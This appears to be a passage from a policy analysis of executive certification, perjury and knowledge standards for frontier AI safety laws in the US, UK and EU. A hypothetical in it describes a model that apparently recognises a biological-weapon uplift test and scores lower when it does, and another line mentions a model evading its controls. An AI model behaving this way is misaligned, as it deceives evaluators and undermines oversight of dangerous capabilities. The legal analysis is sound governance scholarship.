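A 2024 California bill originally required a senior executive at each frontier developer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was following the state's safety rules. Legislators removed the criminal penalty before they passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Three states have since enacted safety laws for frontier developers, but none requires an executive to certify the company's safety work.

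### California's certificate under penalty of perjury

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in February 2024. As it stood on 5 June, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It provided for three certificates, all to be signed under penalty of perjury.

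| When | What the developer certified | Who had to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, if the developer claimed an exemption | Why the model would have no hazardous capability | Not specified |
| Within 30 days after release | Whether an exemption applied, and the methods and results of the capability tests | Not specified |
| Every year, for models without an exemption | Compliance with the safety duties, the model's hazardous capabilities, and the risk that the company's safety protocol was not enough | The chief technology officer or someone more senior |

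A capability was hazardous if it could enable, for example, a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does $500 million of damage.

By signing the annual certificate, the officer would have sworn to the developer's compliance with both duties that were easy to check and duties that called for judgement. The developer had to be able to shut the model down promptly and give the state a copy of its safety protocol, both of which were easy to check. It took judgement to decide whether the protocol provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would be sufficient, and whether the developer had taken any other measures that were "reasonably necessary". The bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but did not define it further.

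Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, objected in a June 2024 letter that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their models. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. An honest mistake is indeed not perjury, but California's perjury law also treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An officer who swore to compliance without checking might therefore have risked prosecution, and arguably a certificate should create that risk. The better objection was that nobody could say in advance when a claim of "reasonable assurance" would be false, the same defect that got the Wilmington Trust convictions overturned.

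### The amended bill and the veto

Wiener's August amendments turned the certificate into a "statement of compliance" sent to the Attorney General and removed the penalty of perjury. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's supporters, said that the amended bill imposed "no new criminal liability" and that the statements would fall under existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. A deliberate lie might therefore still have been a crime under that existing law. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which courts already apply in negligence cases.

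The version that the California Legislature passed on 29 August kept the signature of the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. Unlike the June version, it also required the signing officer to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed to support the statement, and the contact details of any outsiders relied on. This addition improved the bill because it made part of the statement an account of the officer's own acts, like much of the section 302 certificate.

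The penalties had become too weak to enforce this requirement. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer made up the review without causing harm or an imminent threat, the state could ask a court for an order against the company but could not fine it under that provision. The bill set no penalty for the officer personally.

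Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection concerned certification, so the veto is poor evidence that executive certification is politically impossible. Better evidence is that Wiener dropped the perjury clause to win support, though he kept the signature requirement.

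### Three state laws without an executive's signature

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior people | The safety framework must cover internal governance | The safety framework must cover internal governance; the company must also name three contacts | The framework must cover internal governance; an auditor assesses how the company has designated and empowered senior people |
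| Required signature on safety compliance | None | None | The lead outside auditor |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start of the main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the framework and audit |

New York and Illinois ban false statements about catastrophic risk in almost the same way as California, with the same good-faith exception. Both states also forbid large developers from making false statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. These bans cover blog posts as well as official filings, so they are broader than any certificate, but they bind the company rather than an individual executive. New York's penalty provision applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that misled the public about catastrophic risk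 would break the law without facing that penalty.

An early Senate version of New York's RAISE Act would have required each large developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance and to hire an outside auditor, with the lead auditor signing the report. Penalties would have reached $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. An amendment removed the audit requirement before the governor signed the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it further, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes those changes as bringing the law closer to California's.

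The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming individuals as first, second and third points of contact. These contacts are responsible for receiving inquiries from the state, but the Act sets no personal penalty for answering them badly. By contrast, a manager named under the UK's Online Safety Act can face prosecution if the company lies to the regulator.

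New York could move towards executive certification without a new law. The RAISE Act will be run by a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already requires financial companies' chief executives to sign a yearly cybersecurity filing. The office decides the form and contents of the disclosure statement and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could plausibly ask an officer to sign the statement, or to report each year whether the company had followed its framework. Developers might challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act, and a criminal penalty specific to certification would need legislation.

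### The auditor's signature in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi and colleagues call this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the proposal to require an outsider's signature met far less resistance than the proposal to require an executive's had in California.

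Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules make the auditor a more credible source than the developer's own staff, but the auditor sees the developer's work for only part of the year and relies on records the developer keeps. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This protects trade secrets but would make it harder for the auditor to show later what the developer had disclosed.

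The Act requires the auditor to examine how the developer has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for safety, although the Act's framework provisions do not require the developer to designate anyone. A company that had appointed nobody, or somebody without the power to delay a release, should expect a critical report. This is a mild version of the UK responsibilities map that relies on publicity instead of a regulator's power to ban the manager.

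Illinois's Attorney General may request the audit report, but the company can redact it first. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the full text. SB 1047 is the better model for a drafter who wants prosecutors to compare an executive's statement with the auditor's findings, because the passages a company redacts to protect its security measures may be the ones that contradict the statement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, so no other enforcer could make up for the missing information.

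### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a federal bill from July 2026 that does not appear to have become law by early December. It would classify developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer would have revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, and a "very large" developer would have revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion.

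| Document | Who must provide it | How often | Required signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of compliance with the developer's own framework | Auditors of large and very large developers | Yearly | Lead auditor |
| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | Licensed verifiers of very large developers | At least every six months | Verifier's lead assessment partner |
| Opinion on the developer's planned corrections | The same verifiers | After each assessment | Verifier's lead assessment partner |
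| Developer's response to the assessment | Very large developers | Within 30 days | None |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the time of release | None |

The verifier's partner would certify that the assessment is accurate and omits no material information, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts, and that it followed the regulations. The partner could not limit the certification to what they know, whereas executives can do so for parts of the section 302 certificate. The partner, an outsider, would vouch for a report built on the developer's information, while the people who run the company would sign nothing. The developer's response must include the partner's name and telephone number but need not name an executive.

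It is less clear what the partner would risk. The bill forbids a verifier from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, and the government could revoke its licence, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. The verifier would also be immune from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk materialises. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Businesses could not sue a verifier that knowingly approved useless safeguards, for example, if the model then carried out a cyberattack that cost them $5 billion but injured nobody.

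There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because few firms would agree to check the most dangerous models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But under the bill, a verifier that follows the rules cannot have committed wilful misconduct, so honest firms would lose little if the exception to immunity also covered property damage. The immunity names only the verifying organisation, so it is unclear whether the partner who signs would share it. A lead auditor who signs the yearly compliance audit would have no immunity under this provision unless the auditor was also a licensed verifier.

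Immunity from private claims would not stop a prosecution. Verifiers must send each assessment to the developer and a federal official at the same time, so a partner who knowingly lied in one could be charged under section 1001, the general false-statements law used at Davis-Besse. A developer's employee who lied in the company's response could also be charged. Simultaneous delivery also prevents the company from softening a finished report before the government reads it.

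The bill contains one crime that could apply directly to an executive. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or wilfully directed others to break it, would face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. This resembles the mine safety law's rule against knowingly authorising a violation, and the written order would set a much clearer standard than a general duty to be safe. But the offence would not cover a chief executive who hid the test results that would have led to a suspension.

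The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The ban would very probably cover a state law requiring executives to certify their safety practices. States could still enforce general laws against filing false documents, but these would be less useful if developers no longer had to file anything with the state.

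### Responsibility in the EU code of practice

The EU's approach is to assign responsibility. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies may follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories are companies, not individuals. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter asks developers of models with systemic risk to define who is responsible for that risk at every level of the organisation. It divides the work into four roles:

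- oversight, for example by a committee of the board
- ownership of the risk, by executives such as the head of research or of a product
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer
- assurance that the other arrangements work, for example by a chief audit executive

Companies also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Dividing responsibility this way is useful because it separates the executive who wants to release a model from the one who checks the risk. An investigator would also know whom to question first.

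The code is still far from the UK senior managers regime. No regulator approves the people in these roles, and the code neither requires them to sign for their part of the work nor sets a penalty for doing it carelessly. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine companies that develop general-purpose models, but those fines do not fall on their executives. A legislature that wanted personal liability could start from the code's four roles, require a dated record of who holds each, and attach a duty to take reasonable steps.

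### The accord that executives did sign

In the September 2026 accord with President Trump, chief executives personally signed safety commitments, which none of the laws above requires. But even if Congress gave the accord legal force, it would make a poor certificate because it consists mostly of promises. A promise to maintain robust controls does not become a false statement just because the company later abandons them, so a prosecutor would have to show that the executive never meant to keep it. A yearly statement that the controls had operated since the last report, with a list of failures, would avoid this problem.

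The accord could have some indirect effect. A company that falsely tells customers or investors it has the promised outside auditor may break existing laws against deception. The offence would be the false claim, so the company could avoid the risk by saying nothing.

### What securities certificates cover

Executives of some frontier developers already sign certificates that carry criminal penalties. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed in the United States, so their chief executives and chief financial officers sign the two Sarbanes-Oxley certificates with each quarterly and annual report. Where a company makes a statement about AI safety mainly determines whether those certificates cover it.

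| Statement | Section 302 certificate | Section 906 certificate, with prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| A description of safety testing in the annual report | Covered if it matters to investors, as far as the signatory knows | Covered, if at all, only by the claim that the report "fully complies" with securities law |
| A safety framework or test results on the company's website | Not covered unless the report incorporates them | Not covered unless the report incorporates them |
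| A confidential incident report to a state | Not covered | Not covered |
| Answers to an outside safety auditor | Not covered | Not covered |

Most of the documents that AI safety laws require are in the last three rows. The internal reporting procedures behind the section 302 certificate should bring a serious safety failure to executives' attention, but only if it matters to investors. A failed safety test that delayed a major model might be material at a company that sells little else but immaterial at Alphabet, because the delay would barely affect its advertising business, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

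A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+, but Alphabet told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed developer would risk the same claim if it warned that a model "could" evade its controls after one had already done so.

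Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive and finance chief would come under the same duty once it starts to publish periodic reports. The filing already needs signatures from the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief accounting officer and a majority of the directors. If it contains a material misstatement when it takes effect, investors can sue the people who signed it, who must then show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it said. A wilful lie in the filing is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

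Under US law, signatories are therefore expected to check that one document, much as managers are expected to take reasonable steps under the UK regime. The rules for the later certificates are more lenient about what the signatory did not know. Neither the filing nor the certificates would require Anthropic's executives to tell investors about a danger to the public that was not material to the company's shares. A developer that stays private does not have to provide either.

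## Choosing the state of mind and the defences

An investor suing over a misstatement in Anthropic's share filing would not have to prove that the signatories knew about it, whereas a prosecutor using section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would have to prove that the officer knew the report was false. Anyone drafting an AI certificate has to choose one of these standards or something in between, and the choice largely determines who can be held liable.

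### Five standards

Legislators usually pick from five standards. Here they run from the hardest for a prosecutor to the easiest:

- Wilful: the signatory knew that the statement was false and that signing it was unlawful.
- Knowing: the signatory knew that the statement was false, whether or not he knew the law.
- Reckless: the signatory knew of a substantial and unjustified risk that the statement was false, and signed anyway.
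- Reason to know: the signatory had information that would have told a reasonable person that the statement was false.
- Failure to take reasonable steps: the signatory did less to check the statement, or to prevent the problem, than someone in that job should have done.

A "reason to know" standard depends on the information a manager already has, so a manager whose staff tell him nothing has a defence. A reasonable-steps rule can make him liable for not arranging to hear from them.

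| Standard | Regime | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful | Section 906, higher tier | 20 years and $5 million |
| Wilful | FRONTIER Act (a bill), breaking an emergency order | 10 years and $1 million per violation |
| Wilful | Section 1001, used at Davis-Besse and probably available for Facebook's certificates | 5 years |
| Wilful | US mine safety law, criminal offence | 1 year and $250,000, or 5 years and $500,000 for a repeat offence |
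| Knowing | Section 906, lower tier | 10 years and $1 million |
| Knowing | Section 110(f), false mine records | 5 years and $10,000 |
| Knowing | Section 50.5, deliberate misconduct in the nuclear industry | Ban or civil fine |
| Knowing, or swearing to something not known to be true | California's SB 1047 as first drafted | Prison for perjury (never enacted) |
| Reckless, with very poor conduct and a failed bank | Section 36, UK banking | 7 years and an unlimited fine |
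| Unsettled | Section 302 certificate | Civil penalty |
| Reason to know | Section 110(c), mine managers | Civil fine |
| Reasonable steps | UK Online Safety Act, named manager | 2 years |
| Reasonable steps | UK senior managers regime | Fine with no fixed limit, and a ban |
| No personal fault | Section 304 clawback | Repayment of a year's bonus and share profits |
| No personal fault | Reactor operator's licence | Action against the operator |
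| Varies, but only the company pays | New York's cybersecurity rule; the California, New York and Illinois AI laws | None |

A standard that is easier to prove sometimes carries a heavier penalty. A manager can go to prison under the Online Safety Act for failing to take reasonable steps, while a nuclear engineer who knowingly misleads the regulator faces only a ban or a civil fine under section 50.5.

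### How courts read "knowing" and "wilful"

Both tiers of section 906 apply to an officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it does not meet the section's requirements, and the higher tier also requires that the officer do so "willfully" (U.S. Code, *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, 2021). On the usual reading, which follows the Supreme Court's decision in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), "willfully" requires proof that the officer also knew he was breaking the law.

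The lawyer Gerald Walpin, in *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*, doubted that courts could distinguish between the tiers. He cited *Liparota v. United States* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" using food stamps in an unauthorised way required knowing that the use was unauthorised. By the same logic, an officer could not know that a report broke the requirements without knowing what they were, so even the lower tier would require knowledge of the law. Walpin also expected that the evidence for one tier would nearly always prove the other. Prosecutors could then offer the ten-year maximum to defendants who pleaded guilty and keep the 20-year maximum for those who went to trial.

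The second objection is more persuasive. It is hard to imagine a finance chief of a listed company knowingly certifying false accounts and believing this is lawful. Courts have had few chances to settle the question because few section 906 cases reach trial. Richard Scrushy challenged the higher tier in *United States v. Scrushy*, in the Northern District of Alabama. According to Plourd, Scrushy's lawyer, Sjoblom, argued that the section did not specify a state of mind, which is hard to reconcile with a text that uses both "knowing" and "willfully". JURIST's *District court upholds constitutionality of Sarbanes-Oxley Act in first challenge* (2004) reported that the judge, Karon Bowdre, held that jurors should weigh any unclear standards. According to Accounting Today's *Judge Rejects Scrushy Challenge in First SOX Test*, they would first decide whether the reports failed to present HealthSouth's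 finances fairly, and then whether Scrushy had certified them knowing this.

Section 1001 requires a false statement to be both knowing and wilful, and the Justice Department has changed its interpretation of that requirement. Under its archived manual, *Knowingly and Willfully*, prosecutors could prove both elements by showing that the defendant acted deliberately and knew the statement was false. In March 2014 the department told the Supreme Court that a parallel offence for health-care fraud also required knowledge that the conduct was unlawful, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2014). It later said the same of section 1001, as Mondaq's *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions* reports. In *United States v. Kelechi Ajoku*, an appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury had not been instructed that the defendant must have known the conduct was unlawful.

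An AI law could avoid most of these disputes by having one tier and requiring a warning above the signature that knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime. Signatories could not then plausibly claim that they didn't know the law.

The federal perjury offence offers another useful wording. It covers anyone who wilfully signs as true a material matter "which he does not believe to be true", according to the U.S. Code (2010). An executive who has no idea whether the safety tests took place arguably does not believe that they did. The prosecutor would have to show that he lacked the belief he claimed, but not that he knew the truth.

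### Wilful blindness

Courts can treat wilful blindness, also called conscious avoidance or deliberate ignorance, as knowledge. The leading American case is Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer.

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, and products for overseas markets do not usually carry US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any US patents, but did not tell him that it was a copy. He did not find SEB's patent, and wrote a letter saying that the design infringed none of the patents he had found. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent.

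In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that SEB had to prove knowledge, but could do so by showing wilful blindness. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices rejected the lower court's looser test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test, because the justices could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

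Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge", because a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is not so. He thought that how much blame willfully blind people deserve may depend on their reasons for remaining blind, and that legislators should decide the question. He objected that the Court appeared to be settling it for all federal crimes that require knowledge without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) agreed that the ruling could reach that far.

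A legislature can meet Kennedy's main objection by writing the test into the offence. Otherwise, the law may treat the same evidence in two ways. This happened to David Geisen of Davis-Besse, whose conviction could not settle whether he should be banned.

It is less clear what counts as a deliberate action. In *United States v. Lewis*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that *Global-Tech* "did not unsettle circuit law". In *United States v. Fofanah*, a 2014 case about stolen vehicles, the same court did not decide whether the judge should have told the jury about conscious avoidance, because any error was harmless. Judge Leval wrote in a concurring opinion that conscious avoidance is a state of mind and requires no active steps, but that failing to try hard enough to learn the truth is not sufficient. On his view, an executive who leaves a folder closed because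 he expects to find a failed test in it could be guilty, while one who is too busy to open it should not be. The evidence against the two might look identical. Requiring executives to certify what they have read would avoid this problem, as it might have at Davis-Besse.

### The trial of Bernard Ebbers

Judges have instructed juries on deliberate ignorance in the trials of several executives, including Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling of Enron. The case of Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, shows what evidence can justify the instruction.

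WorldCom's largest expense was leasing capacity on other companies' telephone networks. To meet profit forecasts, its staff recorded hundreds of millions of dollars of these costs as investments. In 2005 a jury convicted its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, of conspiracy, securities fraud and making seven false filings, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. The filings predated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so section 906 did not apply.

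Ebbers testified that he never believed any of the filings were untrue. The Second Circuit held in *United States v. Ebbers* (2006) that his own testimony justified the jury instruction on conscious avoidance. He had a procedure for signing documents, including the annual reports, without reading them in full, and he threw away a budget report unread. A rational juror could conclude from this that he was trying not to know whether the filings were true.

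Whether the jurors relied on this is unknown, because there was also strong evidence that Ebbers did know. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, told him the treatment of the lease costs "wasn't right", and Ebbers later approved it. Ebbers also had Sullivan remove the cost figures from internal reports. After a director began asking about a programme for finding extra revenue, Ebbers told colleagues to make the next board presentation less detailed and leave the programme out.

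Defence lawyers object that the instruction invites jurors to convict people who merely did not try hard enough to learn the truth. Ebbers is a poor example of that danger, since the jury had plenty of other evidence. A prosecutor with only the unread reports would have had a much weaker case.

### Good faith

A signatory acts in good faith if he honestly believes the statement. Good faith defeats a charge of knowing or wilful falsehood, and normally one of recklessness, but it does not excuse a failure to take reasonable steps. In Ebbers's case, the Second Circuit acknowledged that an honest attempt to follow accounting rules can rebut an intent to deceive, even if experts disagree about what the rules require. The rules are no defence for someone who chooses an accounting method in order to mislead investors.

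An executive can manufacture good faith by arranging to hear as little as possible, for example by asking for short summaries and discouraging bad news.

California's SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law does not excuse an honest mistake that no careful company would have made, so it comes close to punishing negligence.

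The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has the same exemption, but it has much less effect there. The bill forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, in its report on a new model. An honest mistake, however unreasonable, does not break this rule, so a developer that makes one does not need the exemption. The exemption might help a developer that knowingly gives an approximate figure or leaves out a dangerous detail. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

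The same bill penalises any material misrepresentation or omission in a very large developer's response to its outside verifier, with no mention of knowledge or good faith. It also does not specify who must prove that the exemption for model reports applies. A drafter who extends such an exemption to individuals should specify who bears that burden, because the developer will hold most of the evidence about what was reasonable.

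### Relying on other people

A sub-certification helps an executive if the person who signed it knew the facts, but it stops helping once someone tells the executive otherwise, even in conversation. Clean sub-certifications from the accounts department could not have protected Ebbers if the jurors believed Sullivan. Under a reasonable-steps rule, the defence can fail even when nobody contradicted the assurance, as it did for Carlos Abarca of TSB, who had not tested the assurance he received.

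Companies can create this defence by choosing who signs and what the form asks. A head of testing can truthfully sign that she knows of no failed tests if her staff have kept the failures from her. The people who ran each test should therefore sign too. Even then, a tester can truthfully answer "yes" if the form asks only whether he completed the test.

Advice from a lawyer or outside expert is good evidence of honesty if the client gave the adviser all the important facts and followed the advice. The lawyer's letter to Pentalpha was no use as a defence because the lawyer did not know about the copying. At WorldCom, an employee testified that a vice-president had asked her to prepare a new version of a monthly revenue report, with unallocated items moved into ordinary sales categories. Prosecutors argued that this version was for the outside auditors. An adviser who sees only a document like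 this can sincerely give an opinion that protects a dishonest client.

An AI developer could do something similar by giving an outside evaluator an older version of the model, or only two days to test it. The evaluator's letter should list which model version and records the evaluator received and how long it had for testing, and the executive should certify that the list is complete. The advice must also be on a subject the adviser understands. A lawyer can tell an executive whether he must report a failed test, but not whether the model is dangerous.

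### Ambiguous rules and paper records

The Wilmington Trust executives won their appeal because no rule defined "past due" for the loans in question. Ebbers lost with a related argument, that prosecutors should have had to prove that WorldCom's accounts broke generally accepted accounting principles. The Second Circuit replied that his offence was intentionally misleading investors, which is possible even in accounts that follow particular rules. Ambiguity in the rules is thus a better defence against a charge of lying about compliance than against a charge of deliberately misleading people. Widening an AI offence to cover misleading statements would help prosecutors, but they would still have to prove intent to mislead.

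Frontier developers can create ambiguity more easily than banks, because they write their own safety frameworks. If a framework promises "appropriate testing", almost any certificate of compliance will be defensible. The law could require the company to write down, before each test, which results count as a failure, so that nobody could choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.

Documented reasonable steps matter most under the two UK regimes, where liability depends on what the manager did. The defence should succeed if records from the time show that she asked sensible questions and acted on the answers. But such records are easy to fake by writing minutes that describe "robust challenge" at a meeting where nobody challenged anything. Investigators can compare the minutes with emails and check whether the process ever changed a decision. A year of records with no repeated test or delayed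 release suggests that nobody was checking.

### One certificate under every standard

Suppose a chief executive named Marsh signs a certificate that a new model "passed every safety test in the company's framework". One test measures how often the model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and a score above 20% is a fail. The junior team that ran the test recorded 12%. They suspected that the model had detected that it was being tested, so they removed the clues that could have revealed this, ran the test again and got 31%.

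The team reported both scores and their doubts in writing. Their manager, who wanted to keep the release date, gave only the first score in a two-page summary for Marsh. The head of testing signed a sub-certification after seeing the same summary. Marsh read the summary and the sub-certification, asked no questions and signed. Under the framework, the second score was a failure, so Marsh's statement was false.

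| Standard | Marsh's position | Added fact that would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful | Not guilty | A tester told him about the 31% score, and the form warned him that a false certificate is a crime. |
| Knowing | Not guilty | A tester told him about the 31% score. |
| Knowing, through wilful blindness | Not guilty | He believed that the second run had probably failed and told the manager to keep its score out of the summary. |
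| Reckless | Not guilty | He knew that the model had recognised other tests and that nobody had ruled it out here, and signed anyway. |
| Reason to know | Probably not liable | The summary mentioned a second run but gave no score for it. |
| Reasonable steps | Probably liable | He had asked every test team for its unresolved doubts, and the manager had hidden this team's reply. |

The added fact in the last row would clear Marsh. The cases in the middle of the table are harder. If he had overheard that the biology team was "unhappy", he would have known of some risk, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that he thought a failed test was highly probable.

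The manager is the most obviously guilty person, but he signed nothing. Prosecutors could charge him if the law also punished causing a false certificate, as section 1001 did in the case of Andrew Siemaszko at Davis-Besse. If the law covered only signatories, nobody would be guilty of a knowing offence, although the manager and the whole junior team knew that the model had failed.

Suppose the certificate had also said, "I have read the report of every team that ran a test." Marsh knows he has not, so on the original facts he would be guilty of a knowing falsehood under the same standard. A drafter can often achieve more by changing what the executive certifies than by lowering the required state of mind.

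### Whether to lower the threshold

The main argument for a lower threshold is that prosecutors can seldom prove what senior people knew. In Devereux Chambers' *Risk, recklessness and policing the financial markets*, the barrister Jonathan Fisher argues for criminalising reckless risk-taking. He cites Johnny Cameron, who chaired the Royal Bank of Scotland's investment banking division and admitted to investigators that he had not fully understood the complex debt products it traded. The bank lost £12.2 billion on credit trading in 2008. Fisher also notes that courts jailed the traders Nick Leeson and Kweku Adoboli for hiding their losses, not for the gambling that caused them.

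A recklessness standard fits the traders better than it fits Cameron. The traders knew they were gambling, but someone who does not understand a product may be unaware of its risks. A law would need one of the two lowest standards to cover him, or to cover an AI executive who does not understand the tests he certifies.

Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, describe two other ways American prosecutors have tried to get around the problem. Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, an executive can go to jail without having known of any wrongdoing. The "collective knowledge" doctrine adds together what different employees knew. That may be a fair way to judge a company, but it would make Marsh guilty because of a report he never saw.

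Sjoblom made the opposing argument when he defended Scrushy, complaining that section 906 criminalised signing long reports that other people had prepared. The objection is weak when the offence requires knowledge, but it has real force against a lower threshold. Marsh's own manager deceived him. After a disaster, the question an executive failed to ask will look obvious, although it was one of hundreds they could have asked beforehand.

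Long sentences make this more worrying. When the Second Circuit upheld Ebbers's 25-year sentence, it said that under such severe sentencing guidelines even "wafer-thin evidence of fraud" might force a guilty plea. The threat of a long sentence will be credible in more cases if prosecutors have less to prove.

Supporters can reply that a reasonable-steps rule would punish Marsh for his own failure to ask, not for the manager's lie. He decided who reported to him and how much detail they gave. A high threshold also rewards executives who arrange not to know. The reply is good when the executive ignored an obvious danger, but weaker for Marsh, who read what he received and had a signed assurance.

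The best compromise is to make the penalty depend on the standard of fault. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate, or knowingly causes somebody else to sign one, could go to prison. The definition of knowledge would include wilful blindness. Recklessness could perhaps also lead to prison, with a shorter maximum sentence. Failing to take reasonable steps would lead to fines and bans, as in UK finance. Prison for that failure, as in the Online Safety Act, is easier to defend when the duty is only to answer a regulator's questions. On the original facts, the manager who hid the second score could go to prison for causing the false certificate, although he signed nothing. Marsh would risk a fine and his job.

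## Whether AI safety has standards definite enough to certify against

Marsh's certificate was false because his company's framework set a limit of 20% and the model had scored 31%. Without that limit, a prosecutor could not have shown that he had signed anything untrue. Real developers choose their own limits, tests and definitions, and can change them.

### What accountants and nuclear engineers rely on

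A finance chief who signs a company's accounts can rely on established rules and standards. Accounting rules determine how to record a sale, a lease or an unpaid bill, and auditing standards govern how the outside auditor checks those entries. For internal controls, most large US companies use a framework that COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, first published in 1992. Many of the people who apply these rules are licensed accountants who could lose their licences for breaking them.

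NRC regulations require nuclear plants to follow parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler and pressure vessel code. The code specifies which welds a plant must inspect, by what method and how often, and how large a crack can be before the plant must repair it or justify leaving it. Two qualified inspectors who measure the same crack should usually reach the same conclusion.

Accounting and engineering standards still leave room for judgement. If customers owe a company $100 million, one competent accountant might expect 4% of it to go unpaid and another 6%, a difference of $2 million in reported profit. Either figure is defensible, but zero would not be if the company's records showed that some customers default every year. Engineering codes also have gaps. The NRC, for example, ordered regular inspections of reactor heads only after the head at Davis-Besse had nearly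 failed.

AI developers have no comparable records of catastrophes. Two experts' estimates of the risk from a model can therefore differ by a factor of ten, and neither expert can show that the other is wrong.

### What exists for AI

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in US and international rules for frontier developers: a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All four require a company to have a process, but they do not specify what result is good enough.

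| Standard | What it provides | Would two competent assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute (2023) | Voluntary advice on managing AI risks | It has no pass mark, so there is no verdict to reach. |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard (2023) | Requirements for how a company manages AI, which an outside body can certify | Usually, but only about whether the company has the required procedures. |
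| EU code of practice (2025) | Commitments to assess, reduce and report systemic risk | Yes about whether a report exists or who holds a role, but often not about whether a risk is acceptable. |
| Harmonised European standards | Apparently nothing yet for frontier models | They have nothing to apply. |
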